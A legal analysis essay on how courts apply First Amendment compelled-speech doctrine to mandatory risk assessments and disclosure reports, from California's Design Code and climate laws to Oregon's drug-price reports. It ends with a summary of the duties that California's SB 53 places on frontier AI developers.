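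The reference to a particular message is hard to reconcile with the facts. The judges supported it by citing *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which California had written notices for pregnancy clinics to post, including one about state-funded abortion. Under the Design Code, companies wrote their own reports and could have concluded that a service posed no risk. Perhaps the judges meant that the law forced every company to accept that some lawful content harms children. The censorship reason fits the Design Code much better, but it can't be extended to a report that has nothing to do with content.

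### How the assessment failed the test

The Ninth Circuit assumed that California had a compelling interest in protecting children and asked whether the assessment was the least restrictive way to serve that interest. The state had described its interest in two ways, and the assessment failed under each for somewhat different reasons.

California said it wanted to stop companies from pushing unwanted material at children, such as videos promoting self-harm. The panel thought the duty covered far more. It quoted the American Civil Liberties Union, which argued in a brief that companies would have to consider anything that might cause grief or distress to a minor. That would include mental health forums that teenagers use for support, news about war and school shootings, and a teenager's own post about a breakup or a college rejection.

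The judges listed less restrictive options, such as voluntary content filters and education for parents and children, in one sentence and discussed no evidence of how well they would work. Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government, so California had to show why these options would be inadequate. The Supreme Court relied on a similar alternative in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), which the panel cited for the strict scrutiny test. It rejected limits on sexually explicit cable channels because households could ask their cable company to block them.

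The state's other interest was in making companies think ahead about how their data practices and product designs might harm children. Content filters don't help much with that, because they won't stop a game from selling a child's location, so the panel gave other reasons. Two items on the list, on features that prolong use and on sensitive data, did relate to this interest but were worded too generally to give businesses much help in identifying harmful practices. Five of the other items concerned content, which the judges called "hardly evidence of narrow tailoring".

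The judges also suggested another disclosure law as a less restrictive way for California to serve this interest. It would have covered data practices and design without reference to whether children might see harmful content. That would be an odd suggestion if every compelled risk report had the same constitutional defect.

### What the judges left undecided

In footnote 7, the panel left open whether an assessment limited to prolonged use and sensitive data would survive. It did not need to decide, because most of the list was about content.

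Neither the footnote nor the judges' list of content-related items includes the item on whether a product's algorithms could harm children. That item could belong in either group, because an algorithm can harm a child by recommending videos about self-harm, or by learning when she is about to stop watching and sending her a notification.

A legislature also can't assume that a rule avoids strict scrutiny because it concerns product design. In the separate suit over SB 976, another Ninth Circuit panel held that a rule requiring minors' accounts to hide a post's like and share counts by default was content-based and probably failed strict scrutiny as applied to NetChoice's members. The decision means that some design features count as speech. But a like count is itself information shown to users, so the decision doesn't settle whether a state could require a confidential report on autoplay.

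The judges' broadest reassurance was that requiring businesses to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government "might not create a problem". They objected to the Design Code because it made businesses measure and disclose the risk that children would see "disfavored speech online". They did not say which other risks they had in mind, or decide that requiring businesses to disclose them would be constitutional.

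### The comparison with California's privacy law

That reassurance was a reply to the Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology, which had warned in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that blocking the Design Code's assessment would threaten a similar requirement in the California Consumer Privacy Act. The court called the two requirements "vastly different in kind" because the privacy law made large businesses publish counts of privacy requests.

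The comparison was accurate about the counts, but the same privacy law also called for real risk assessments. A draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023), written eight months before the ruling, quotes the provision, which directed regulators to require assessments "identifying and weighing" the benefits of processing personal information against the risks to consumers. The judges cited the provision but didn't mention the weighing. The regulations to implement the provision did not exist yet.

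The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a risk assessment before a business starts certain activities, such as processing sensitive personal information or using automated technology to make significant decisions about people. For activities that began earlier and are still going on, the assessments are due by 31 December 2027 (Alston & Bird, 2026).

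One of the agency's examples is a dating app that plans to give an analytics company its users' precise location, ethnicity and medical information. Much of the app's assessment would be factual: which data it will share, with whom, for what purpose, how long it will keep the data, and roughly how many users are affected. But the app would also have to identify the benefits to itself, its users and the public, and the negative impacts on users' privacy, which the agency says can include emotional distress, or stigma if an app reveals somebody's sexual preferences. The business must then determine whether the risks outweigh the benefits.

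The app's operator cannot decide from counts alone whether better analytics are worth a given chance of humiliating some users, because that decision requires a value judgment. The panel's contrast between the opinions required by the Design Code and the figures required by the privacy law is therefore much less sharp than it looked in 2024.

The final rules differ from the Design Code in ways that help the state. They concern a business's own handling of personal information, and the harms they list come mainly from that handling. They also put less pressure on a business to change what it does. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), earlier drafts prohibited processing whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits. The final version only makes restricting or prohibiting such processing the "goal" of an assessment.

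There is a further difference in the wording. For seven of the nine parts of an assessment, the California Privacy Protection Agency tells businesses to "identify and document" the information in a report. For the other two, benefits and negative impacts, it says only "identify". This looks deliberate. Read literally, a business must think about whether its plans could humiliate people, but it doesn't have to put its conclusion in the report. The report would still have to list the planned safeguards and state whether the business will go ahead. (The literal reading isn't certain, because businesses must also update an assessment when new negative impacts appear, which is difficult without a written record of the old ones.)

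The wording matters because the state can demand the reports. For each year in which it conducts assessments, a business must tell the state how many it did and which categories of information they covered, and include an executive's attestation under penalty of perjury. It does not have to file the reports themselves, but it must provide them within 30 days if the agency or the Attorney General asks.

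Friel, a lawyer at Squire Patton Boggs who writes from a business perspective, drew a similar line in *Constitutional Overreach of Privacy Impact Assessments* (2025), when the rules were still in draft. He thought short factual summaries and an executive's attestation were fairly safe. He saw more danger in giving the state access to a full analysis of risks and benefits, since that would compel opinions about what counts as a privacy harm and what justifies it. He suggested protecting the analysis from compelled disclosure and requiring only a description of the data, purposes and safeguards. The final rules come close to this if the literal reading is correct. By Friel's count, 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws required some kind of assessment, so the answer matters well beyond California.

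### The broad and narrow readings

The broad reading of the 2024 ruling is that any opinion about risk that the law makes a company write is protected speech. Privacy World (2025), a blog of Friel's firm, took roughly this view while the privacy rules were in draft. It cited the ruling for the claim that requiring businesses to publish assessments containing value judgments compels speech and is subject to at least intermediate scrutiny, and possibly strict scrutiny. This is slightly inaccurate, because the Design Code reports were confidential rather than published, but the ruling did treat a forced opinion as speech.

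On the narrow reading, strict scrutiny applies only to required opinions about other people's lawful expression. EPIC said the problem the court found was a duty to evaluate whether data practices might direct children toward harmful content. Before the ruling, the ACLU of Northern California (2024) had proposed much the same boundary in the brief that the panel quoted, arguing for lower scrutiny of factual disclosures about data collection and strict scrutiny of content-based burdens on publishing. Goldman's broad-sounding warning about mandatory risk assessments also concerned publishers having to give opinions on content.

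Both readings have support in the opinion, but some passages carry more authority than others. Later courts must follow a holding, which is a legal conclusion the court needed to reach its result, but not dicta, which are remarks it could have left out. The Ninth Circuit takes a broader view of what is binding. Under *Barapind v. Enomoto* (2005), a panel's conclusion counts as circuit law if the issue was relevant to the outcome and the panel resolved it after reasoned consideration, even if the panel could have decided the case without resolving that issue.

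| Point in the 2024 opinion | Question it answers | Authority | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making businesses opine on potential harm to children compels speech | Does review apply? | Holding | Broad |
| Forced disclosure of even purely commercial information triggers review | Does review apply? | Reasoning for the holding | Broad |
| The opinions concern harms from speech, including other people's speech, so they are not commercial | How strict is review? | Holding | Narrow |
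| The duty compels a message about controversial issues | How strict is review? | Holding | Either |
| The duty makes businesses censor speech based on its content | Both | Holding | Narrow |
| Disclosing certain other risks "might not create a problem" | Unclear | Dicta | Narrow |
| A shorter assessment of design features and sensitive data (footnote 7) | None | Left undecided | Neither |

The table lists censorship as a holding on both questions. The panel could have applied the First Amendment on the compelled-speech ground alone, but it considered censorship at length and relied on it again when it chose strict scrutiny. Friel calls the remark about other risks dicta, however, and the *Barapind* rule doesn't make it binding because the judges did not resolve that issue.

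The judges' own summary of their decision also favors the narrow reading. At the start of the 2024 opinion, they wrote that the unconstitutional requirement was to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would encounter harmful material. Court staff used similar words to summarize the Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling, though such summaries have no legal force.

The broad and narrow readings are mostly compatible. The broad reading is right about when the First Amendment applies. Nothing in the compelled-speech holding depends on content, and the panel's phrase "potential harm to children" could include harm from a leaked address. The narrow reading better explains why this particular duty faced strict scrutiny and failed. A company can therefore rely on the ruling to make a state defend almost any compelled risk opinion in court, but it can't assume that the state will have to satisfy strict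 scrutiny.

They do conflict if somebody uses the broad reading to claim strict scrutiny for every compelled opinion. The dating app shows how unclear the law is. If the company had to write that sharing medical data would probably distress some users, the First Amendment would apply, but the censorship reason for strict scrutiny would not, since nobody would have to remove anyone's speech. The lenient test, as the panel described it, would not fit either, because a prediction isn't purely factual. The statement also isn't an advertisement, which counts against treating it as commercial speech. Friel thinks at least intermediate scrutiny would apply. The judges did not have to decide. A frontier AI developer's estimate of its model's risks would often raise the same problem.

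The outcome would then depend largely on the meaning of "controversial", which the panel never defined. If it means a subject on which the public is bitterly divided, as with abortion in *NIFLA*, few privacy assessments would qualify, although the agency's own examples of distress include the disclosure that someone bought emergency contraception. A great many would qualify if the company only has to disagree with what the law makes it say, because a business that wants to sell data will usually dispute that the sale does more harm than good.

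## How have courts treated other reports that businesses must write?

The 2024 panel never defined "controversial", but the Ninth Circuit has applied the word in cases about warnings on phones, weedkiller and potato chips. Since August 2024 it has also ruled on compulsory reports about content moderation, drug prices and greenhouse gases. Businesses won some of these cases and states won others.

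In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished two kinds of duty. A direct disclosure requirement makes a business tell its customers or the public something, as a warning label does. A government reporting requirement makes it tell an agency, which may then publish the information. The court thought the method for choosing a level of review was fairly well settled for direct disclosures but much less clear for reports.

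### When is a warning controversial?

Berkeley, California, made phone retailers tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra could expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. CTIA, a wireless industry group, objected that the notice made phones sound dangerous. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and refused to block the ordinance.

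The judges found the required text literally true. They recognized that people disagree about whether phones harm anyone, but they did not think a true statement becomes controversial just because it can be connected to a disputed subject. They read *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-clinic case, as being about a notice that forced clinics to take sides in a heated political dispute.

The glyphosate warning did worse in court, where the Ninth Circuit kept it blocked in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). A World Health Organization agency had classed the weedkiller as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other regulators thought it unlikely to cause cancer. The Ninth Circuit held that this scientific disagreement made the warning controversial, and it applied *Central Hudson* review. California had offered a longer text reporting both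 the international finding and the EPA's contrary view, but the majority thought even this version left the impression that glyphosate was unsafe.

A similar dispute arose over acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people roast, bake or fry starchy foods. California law required warnings that acrylamide was known to cause cancer. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits over missing warnings on food. The court reasoned that a shopper would probably take the warning to mean that eating the product raises the risk of cancer, a claim that scientists dispute. A district judge made the injunction permanent in May 2025.

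In the phone case, the judges treated controversy mainly as a matter of politics, and in the two cancer cases they extended it to science. This makes it harder for a state to require businesses to announce a risk before experts agree on it. But all three warnings concerned products that businesses were selling, so the judges used the tests for commercial speech. If a warning about a company's own product is controversial, the lenient test no longer applies, but the law does not necessarily face strict scrutiny.

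### Reports on content moderation

Less than three weeks after the 2024 ruling, the same three judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The case concerned Assembly Bill 587, which required large social media companies to send the Attorney General reports twice a year for the state to publish. Each company had to state whether and how its terms of service defined categories such as hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, and disinformation or misinformation.

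The district court denied X, formerly Twitter, a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in 2024. As the Ninth Circuit later recounted in *Stolfi*, the panel thought the law made companies describe their practices in the state's terms, "implicitly opining on whether and how certain controversial categories of content should be moderated". The panel therefore treated the reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. It thought users could still learn something useful if, for example, a company disclosed whether it moderated a category without having to define it. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce this part of the law.

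These reports demanded much less judgment than the Design Code's. A company only had to describe rules it already had, and it could answer that it had no definition of hate speech. It didn't have to predict harm or plan to remove posts under the reporting duty. *X Corp.* therefore shows that a reporting requirement can face strict scrutiny even if it doesn't require a mitigation plan, at least when the report concerns how a company treats other people's speech.

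Other appeals courts might not go as far. In 2022 the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits used commercial speech doctrine to evaluate state laws that made platforms publish information about their moderation. The Supreme Court set those decisions aside in *Moody*, but on other grounds.

### Reports on drug prices

A 2018 Oregon law requires a drug manufacturer to report to a state agency if a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply and its price rose by 10% or more in the previous calendar year. Most of the report consists of figures, such as the drug's price, sales revenue, profit, manufacturing and marketing costs, and the ten highest prices paid for it abroad.

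But the manufacturer must also give the "factors that contributed to the price increase". The agency's regulations require a narrative explanation of all the major financial and nonfinancial factors behind the decision. The agency posts the reports online, except for trade secrets that the public interest does not require it to release. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and the agency had never published any information they claimed was a trade secret.

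The industry association PhRMA challenged the law on its face. The district judge thought the speech was commercial, but he refused to apply *Zauderer* because the law made manufacturers address a controversial topic and justify their side of it. He held that the reporting requirement failed *Central Hudson* and declared the entire requirement unconstitutional, even though PhRMA had argued only about having to explain price increases.

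On 26 August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed, with Judge Lucy Koh writing for a two-judge majority. She classed the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about particular products on the market, even though that information went to an agency and did not appear in an advertisement. The law passed intermediate scrutiny, so the majority did not have to decide whether the lenient test applied. Unlike the Design Code and X rulings, this one reviewed a final judgment on the claim.

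#### Two ways to choose the level of review

PhRMA argued that every report to the government is compelled speech and faces strict scrutiny unless it is commercial speech. Oregon argued that a report faces strict scrutiny if it makes a business state a political or ideological position, and otherwise usually gets lighter review.

The difference would matter if a state required bridge owners to report corrosion. A corrosion report doesn't advertise or offer anything for sale, or earn the owner any money, so it might not count as commercial speech. On PhRMA's approach, the state would then have to prove that it had no less restrictive way to keep the bridge standing. On Oregon's approach, a judge would apply a test that is easier for the state to meet, because the report contains no ideology.

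The majority preferred Oregon's approach for several reasons:

- The Eighth and D.C. Circuits had already rejected the idea that a report to an agency is compelled speech merely because the law specifies its contents.
- In *Riley* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a duty on professional fundraisers to tell donors how much of the money reached charities. It suggested that the state could instead require fundraisers to file the figures and then publish them itself.
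- Judges developed the tests for commercial speech in cases about advertising. If a court applied them strictly, a price increase announced in every television commercial could get less scrutiny than the same figure in one annual filing.

The last reason addresses the concern that almost any report to a regulator would count as non-commercial speech under the factors the 2024 panel used.

Yet the majority did not adopt Oregon's approach. Oregon would win under either side's approach, so the judges did not decide whether *X Corp.* had bound the circuit to PhRMA's. Their preference for Oregon's approach is useful to a state's lawyers but doesn't bind later panels.

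#### How *Stolfi* reads the 2024 ruling

The Ninth Circuit explained that strict scrutiny in the Design Code and X cases "ultimately turned on the subjective and political or ideological nature" of the required information. Companies in those cases had to say what content harms children or counts as hate speech, while a drug manufacturer explaining a price increase doesn't have to make such judgments.

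In his partial dissent in *Stolfi*, Judge Carlos Bea objected that the 2024 panel had not described the impact assessment as political or ideological. The majority replied that the panel had called the assessment's subjects "highly controversial issues of public concern". That paraphrase is reasonable, but it limits the 2024 ruling in a way the panel never clearly stated. None of the three judges in *Stolfi* had sat on that panel.

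The majority agreed with the 2024 panel that forced disclosure triggers First Amendment scrutiny, even in a report to the government, but said the scrutiny can be as light as rational basis review. Under that test, a law stands if it is reasonably related to a legitimate government purpose. On this view, the other risk reports that the 2024 panel seemed willing to accept would face review but could easily pass.

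Judge Bea accepted the requirement to disclose some figures, including prices, total revenue and how long a drug had been on the market. He would have struck down the requirement to disclose a pricing strategy, because he thought it compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. The majority read him as limiting commercial speech to what people would disclose anyway when proposing a sale. It answered that cigarette companies would not volunteer a health warning, and that businesses do explain their prices, as restaurants did when they added a surcharge for eggs.

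The majority has the better of this exchange, I think most readers would agree, when the explanation is about the manufacturer's own past decision.

 A company knows why it raised a price, even if it would rather not say.

The decision was still influential more than a year later. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Ninth Circuit judges cited rulings on drug-price and climate disclosure at a November 2026 hearing about AI training data.

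### Climate figures and climate-risk reports

The climate case concerned two California laws for large companies that do business in the state, one requiring numbers and the other narratives. Senate Bill 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year, divided into three "scopes". For a large bakery company, Scope 1 would include emissions from the gas burned in its own ovens, and Scope 2 would include those from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 would include emissions from sources it neither owns nor controls, such as the farms that grow its wheat.

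Senate Bill 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and what they are doing to reduce them. Of the laws in this group, SB 261 most resembles the Design Code's duty to identify risks and plan a response.

#### From the injunction to the ruling

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged SB 253 and SB 261 in 2024, and a federal district court in California refused to block either law on 13 August 2025. On 18 November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 while the appeal continued, but not SB 253. It gave no opinion, as Morrison Foerster (2025) noted, so it is unclear whether the judges thought the challengers would win or only wanted a pause. The order came six weeks before thousands of companies were due to publish their first risk reports, according to the Harvard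 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). The Chamber then withdrew an emergency request to the Supreme Court.

Much depended on whether the reports were commercial speech. The challengers' *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025) pointed out that California had never argued that its laws could pass strict scrutiny. At oral argument on 9 January 2026, the judges explored the difference between standardized data and the narrative that SB 261 can require, which involves more judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. JD Supra's *Corporate Speech and Climate Policy Collide* reported that the judges also pressed both sides on how broad and vague the duties were.

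The Ninth Circuit ruled on 9 November 2026, one day before the first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a two-judge majority, concluded that California could keep requiring those reports, but that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violated the First Amendment.

#### A company's own emissions

The Ninth Circuit majority treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions figures as commercial speech because they were facts about a company's own operations and mattered to investors. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority compared the figures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. The majority also stressed that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

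The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and again did not decide whether *Zauderer* governed. It accepted the state's interests in informing investors and reducing emissions, and relied on studies that found emissions fell roughly 7% to 8% under similar reporting mandates. The challengers said the state could have limited the duty to public companies or estimated the emissions itself, but the majority did not think intermediate scrutiny required either.

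Summaries of the ruling differ on whether the court accepted a third interest, preventing misleading environmental claims. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* lists it as accepted. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) says the majority rejected it because the record didn't show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. The second account is probably right, since it gives the court's reasons.

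#### Other companies' emissions

Scope 3 reports also consist of numbers, but the majority thought they contained too little information about the reporting company's own business to be commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement failed.

The bakery would have to ask its farmers for data or rely on industry averages. Morrison Foerster explains that the judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the duty when California could encourage voluntary reporting or make its own estimates. A state estimate was therefore an adequate substitute for Scope 3 reports, but the state did not have to try one for Scopes 1 and 2, in large part because the level of review was different.

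This part of the ruling is harder to reconcile with *Stolfi*. A figure for a farm's emissions isn't an ideological statement, so Oregon's approach would not obviously lead to strict scrutiny. The majority in the climate case seems to have gone directly from finding the speech noncommercial to applying strict scrutiny, as PhRMA wanted courts to do. If later panels do the same, a technical report could face strict scrutiny just because it covers someone else's activities.

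#### Climate-risk narratives

SB 261 failed because it required companies to make judgments, by predicting future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and then deciding how climate change should influence their business models. In the words that WilmerHale quotes, these were "subjective ideological assessments". The majority treated them as non-commercial speech and thought California had less restrictive options, including incentives for voluntary disclosure and direct limits on emissions.

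That result weakens the narrow reading of the 2024 ruling, that strict scrutiny applies only when the state requires opinions about other people's expression. A climate-risk report doesn't make a company judge or remove anyone's speech. *X Corp.* had already shown that strict scrutiny can apply even if the state doesn't require a mitigation plan. Now it can also apply to a report that isn't about speech, if the state forces the company to give a judgment on a politically contested subject.

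It is unclear how much each feature of SB 261 mattered. The reports it required combined predictions with value judgments, addressed a divisive subject, and followed a framework the state prescribed. Requiring predictions can't be enough on its own to invalidate a law unless courts are ready to upset securities law, under which public companies routinely describe the risks that might hurt their business. A forecast of flood damage to one warehouse seems much less ideological than a view on how a company should respond to climate policy, although SB 261 could call for both.

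Judge Mark Bennett, one of the three judges who issued the 2024 ruling, dissented in part and would also have blocked SB 253. He reasoned that emissions figures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. His view would leave many factual reports open to First Amendment challenges, since companies are usually required to publish them because they are useful to investors.

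The district court must still decide whether SB 253 can operate without Scope 3. If it can't, the Scope 1 and Scope 2 duties could fall too. The law has a clause saying its valid parts should survive, which favors the state. Any petition for rehearing was due by 23 November 2026 unless the court granted more time, and either side could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### Reports that courts have long accepted

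Governments require many reports that few people think of as speech. Charities report their finances to the Internal Revenue Service, public companies report executive pay to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and makers of medical devices report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), the First Circuit mentioned "thousands" of such rules, including those for accident reports and tax returns, and said it was mistaken to think they all needed extensive First Amendment analysis. The case concerned a Maine law that required companies that manage drug benefits to disclose conflicts of interest to their clients.

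Two appeals courts have said much the same about reports to an agency. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), Sindel objected to a tax form that required him to name clients who had paid him in cash. The Eighth Circuit held that the form only required him to pass on information his clients had given him, not to spread a message he disagreed with.

*Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) is more useful for narrative reports. Investment managers had to report their holdings to the SEC every quarter. A manager who wanted to keep them confidential might have to describe its investment strategy and explain why disclosure would do harm. Although these explanations required prose and some prediction, the D.C. Circuit applied a test similar to rational basis review and upheld the duty to report to the SEC. It did not decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings, because that dispute wasn't ready for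 a ruling.

The Tenth Circuit went further in *American Target Advertising v. Giani* (2000). Utah required fundraising consultants to explain the factual basis for their revenue projections and to document that any flat fee was reasonable. The state published the filings. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld these requirements as a way to fight fraud. So a state can sometimes require a business to support its forecasts in writing, even when the business helps charities with fully protected speech.

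#### Having to obtain a study and pass it on

*Beeman v. Anthem Prescription Management* (2013) concerned a California law under which companies that process prescription claims for insurers had to obtain studies of what pharmacies charge customers without insurance and send the results to their clients. The companies argued that this compelled them to speak.

The California Supreme Court held that the law only had to satisfy rational basis review, and that it did. The study results were facts about prices, and passing them on did not commit a processor to any opinion about what pharmacies should charge. An insurer would be unlikely to mistake a statistical study for the processor's political views.

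*Beeman* is a helpful precedent for a duty to investigate, but it doesn't settle what the First Amendment requires, because the court was answering a question from the Ninth Circuit about free speech under California's constitution. The processors also didn't have to decide whether the prices were harmful or how to reduce them, while the Design Code required both kinds of judgment about risks to children.

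#### New drugs and dangerous chemicals

Two federal safety laws require far more demanding documents. Before a company can market a new drug, it must give the FDA full reports of its studies on the drug's safety and effectiveness and get the agency's approval. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that holds more than a set amount of certain hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the EPA. The operator must model a worst-case accident, describe the plant's accident history, and explain how it prevents accidents and would respond to one.

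A chlorine plant must report a worst-case scenario, which is a prediction, and a prevention program, which resembles a mitigation plan. But the report is about the plant's own tanks, and EPA rules fix many of the assumptions, including the wind speed. The operator also has separate duties to prevent accidents, which apply whether or not anyone reads the report. These features make it easier to treat the writing as incidental to a rule about conduct.

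Businesses have long accepted both regimes and seem to have rarely challenged either as compelled speech. This suggests that lawyers saw little hope of winning, but a lack of challenges is weaker evidence than a court decision, especially now that challengers can point to SB 261.

#### A securities report that failed

A disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the disclosure appears in a securities filing. After Congress passed a law on minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the SEC required some companies to investigate their supply chains and file reports. Some of them had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

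In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014, reaffirmed in 2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down that required description because it failed even the intermediate test for commercial speech. The majority thought the label forced a company to confess moral responsibility for a war. The rest of the reporting requirement stayed in place because the challengers had contested only the label under the First Amendment. The climate majority's remark that no company had to accept blame for its emissions is consistent with this decision.

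### Do the results form a pattern?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties in technology, published a guide for legislators six months before *Stolfi*. Branum (2025), in *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, sorted transparency duties into three groups and predicted how closely courts would look at each:

- **Disclosures about regulated conduct** show whether a business is obeying some other rule. An employer's software supplier might have to show that its hiring tool complies with discrimination law. Branum expected rational basis review.
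- **Factual commercial disclosures** tell people about a product or service, such as a platform's terms. Branum expected *Zauderer* review if the facts are uncontroversial.
- **Speech about speech** describes or burdens a company's own protected expression, including its editorial decisions. Branum expected heightened and possibly strict scrutiny.

The third group predicts several results well. The Design Code assessment and the *X Corp.* reports belong to it, and courts applied strict scrutiny to both. Laws on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how shareholders should vote, are a newer example. Oklahoma passed a law requiring them to disclose whether they based a recommendation against management on written financial analysis. A federal judge blocked the law for two leading firms on 31 October 2026, after similar orders in Kansas, Indiana and Texas, according to Simpson Thacher (2026).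 A voting recommendation is plainly speech, and the law would have made the firms comment on their own recommendations.

The first group has good support in *Sindel* and *Full Value Advisors*, but the two Supreme Court cases that Branum cites are weaker. In one, a university had to hand over existing records on tenure decisions, and in the other, fruit growers had to pay for advertising. Neither case required a business to write a new report. The drug-price and emissions laws are also hard to place in this group, because their reports weren't a check on compliance with a limit on prices or emissions.

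Branum's advice to tie a report closely to an underlying rule is still sound. The majority in the climate case named direct regulation of emissions as one of the less restrictive options. A state may therefore find it easier to limit an activity and demand records showing compliance than to require a written discussion of an activity it doesn't limit.

Courts upheld the requirements in the middle group under two different tests. Berkeley's phone warning passed the lenient test, while the Ninth Circuit upheld the drug-price reports and the Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures under the harder intermediate test without deciding whether they qualified for the lenient one. The Ninth Circuit's approach is reassuring for states with good evidence, but it leaves the meaning of "controversial" almost as uncertain as before.

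The division doesn't explain the rest of the climate case, where Scope 3 figures and climate-risk narratives faced strict scrutiny even though they aren't speech about speech. Branum warned that a disclosure with a moral message, or one the company disagrees with, might not qualify for the lenient test. The November ruling went further and treated such statements as noncommercial speech.

The Ninth Circuit's recent decisions on mandatory reports are easier to reconcile by looking at what the company has to describe. States have won when a company had to report facts about its own products or operations, including the reasons for its decisions, but have lost when it had to report on outsiders' conduct or take a position on a contested public question. Confidentiality has mattered little. The court ruled against the Design Code's assessments, which were confidential, but allowed Oregon's drug-price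 reports, which the state mostly publishes.

That pattern is only a few years old and comes mostly from divided panels or preliminary rulings. None of these decisions settles how a court should treat a politically neutral but uncertain forecast that a company makes about its own product and sends to a regulator. Many safety reports would contain such forecasts. *Giani* and *Full Value Advisors* point toward lighter review, but a challenger would cite the climate majority's concern about predictions.

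| Decision | Required statement and recipient | Review | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CTIA* (2019) | Phone radiation notice, to customers | *Zauderer* | Upheld | Literally true, no side taken in politics |
| *Wheat Growers* (2023) | Glyphosate cancer warning, to customers | *Central Hudson* | Blocked | Scientists disagree |
| Acrylamide case (2022) | Cancer warning on food, to customers | Commercial speech tests | Blocked | Disputed and misleading |
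| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Risks to children, to the state on request | Strict | Blocked | Opinions about content; censorship |
| *X Corp.* (2024) | Definitions of contested content, to the state and public | Strict | Blocked | Implied opinions on moderation |
| *Stolfi* (2025) | Drug prices and reasons for increases, to the state and mostly public | Intermediate | Upheld | Economic facts about products |
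| Climate case (2026), Scopes 1 and 2 | Company's own and energy emissions, to the state | Intermediate | Not blocked | Facts about own operations |
| Climate case (2026), Scope 3 | Emissions of suppliers and others, to the state | Strict | Probably invalid | Too remote from own business |
| Climate case (2026), SB 261 | Climate-risk narrative, to the public | Strict | Probably invalid | Contested predictions and value judgments |
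| *Full Value Advisors* (2011) | Investment holdings, to the SEC | Similar to rational basis | Upheld | Routine regulation, no ideology |
| Conflict minerals case (2014, 2015) | "Not found" conflict free label, to the SEC and public | Intermediate | Struck down | Implied moral guilt |
| *Beeman* (2013) | Study of pharmacy prices, to clients | Rational basis (state constitution) | Upheld | Facts without opinion |

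## Which frontier AI duties regulate acts, and which compel statements?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier AI developers to write about the dangers of their own models. They also require these developers to act, for example by keeping their safety promises and, in Illinois, by opening their records to an auditor. The defense that a law regulates conduct rather than speech fits some of these duties much better than others. The duties to write and to act are hard to separate, because a single sentence of California's law requires a company to write a document, publish it and follow it.

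### The three laws

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The law, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

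A large developer must write a safety framework describing how it approaches ten topics. The topics include the thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must publish the framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

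Any frontier developer that releases a new model must also publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report is little more than a product label, giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments required by its framework, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework.

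Two other kinds of report go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

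Finally, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks.

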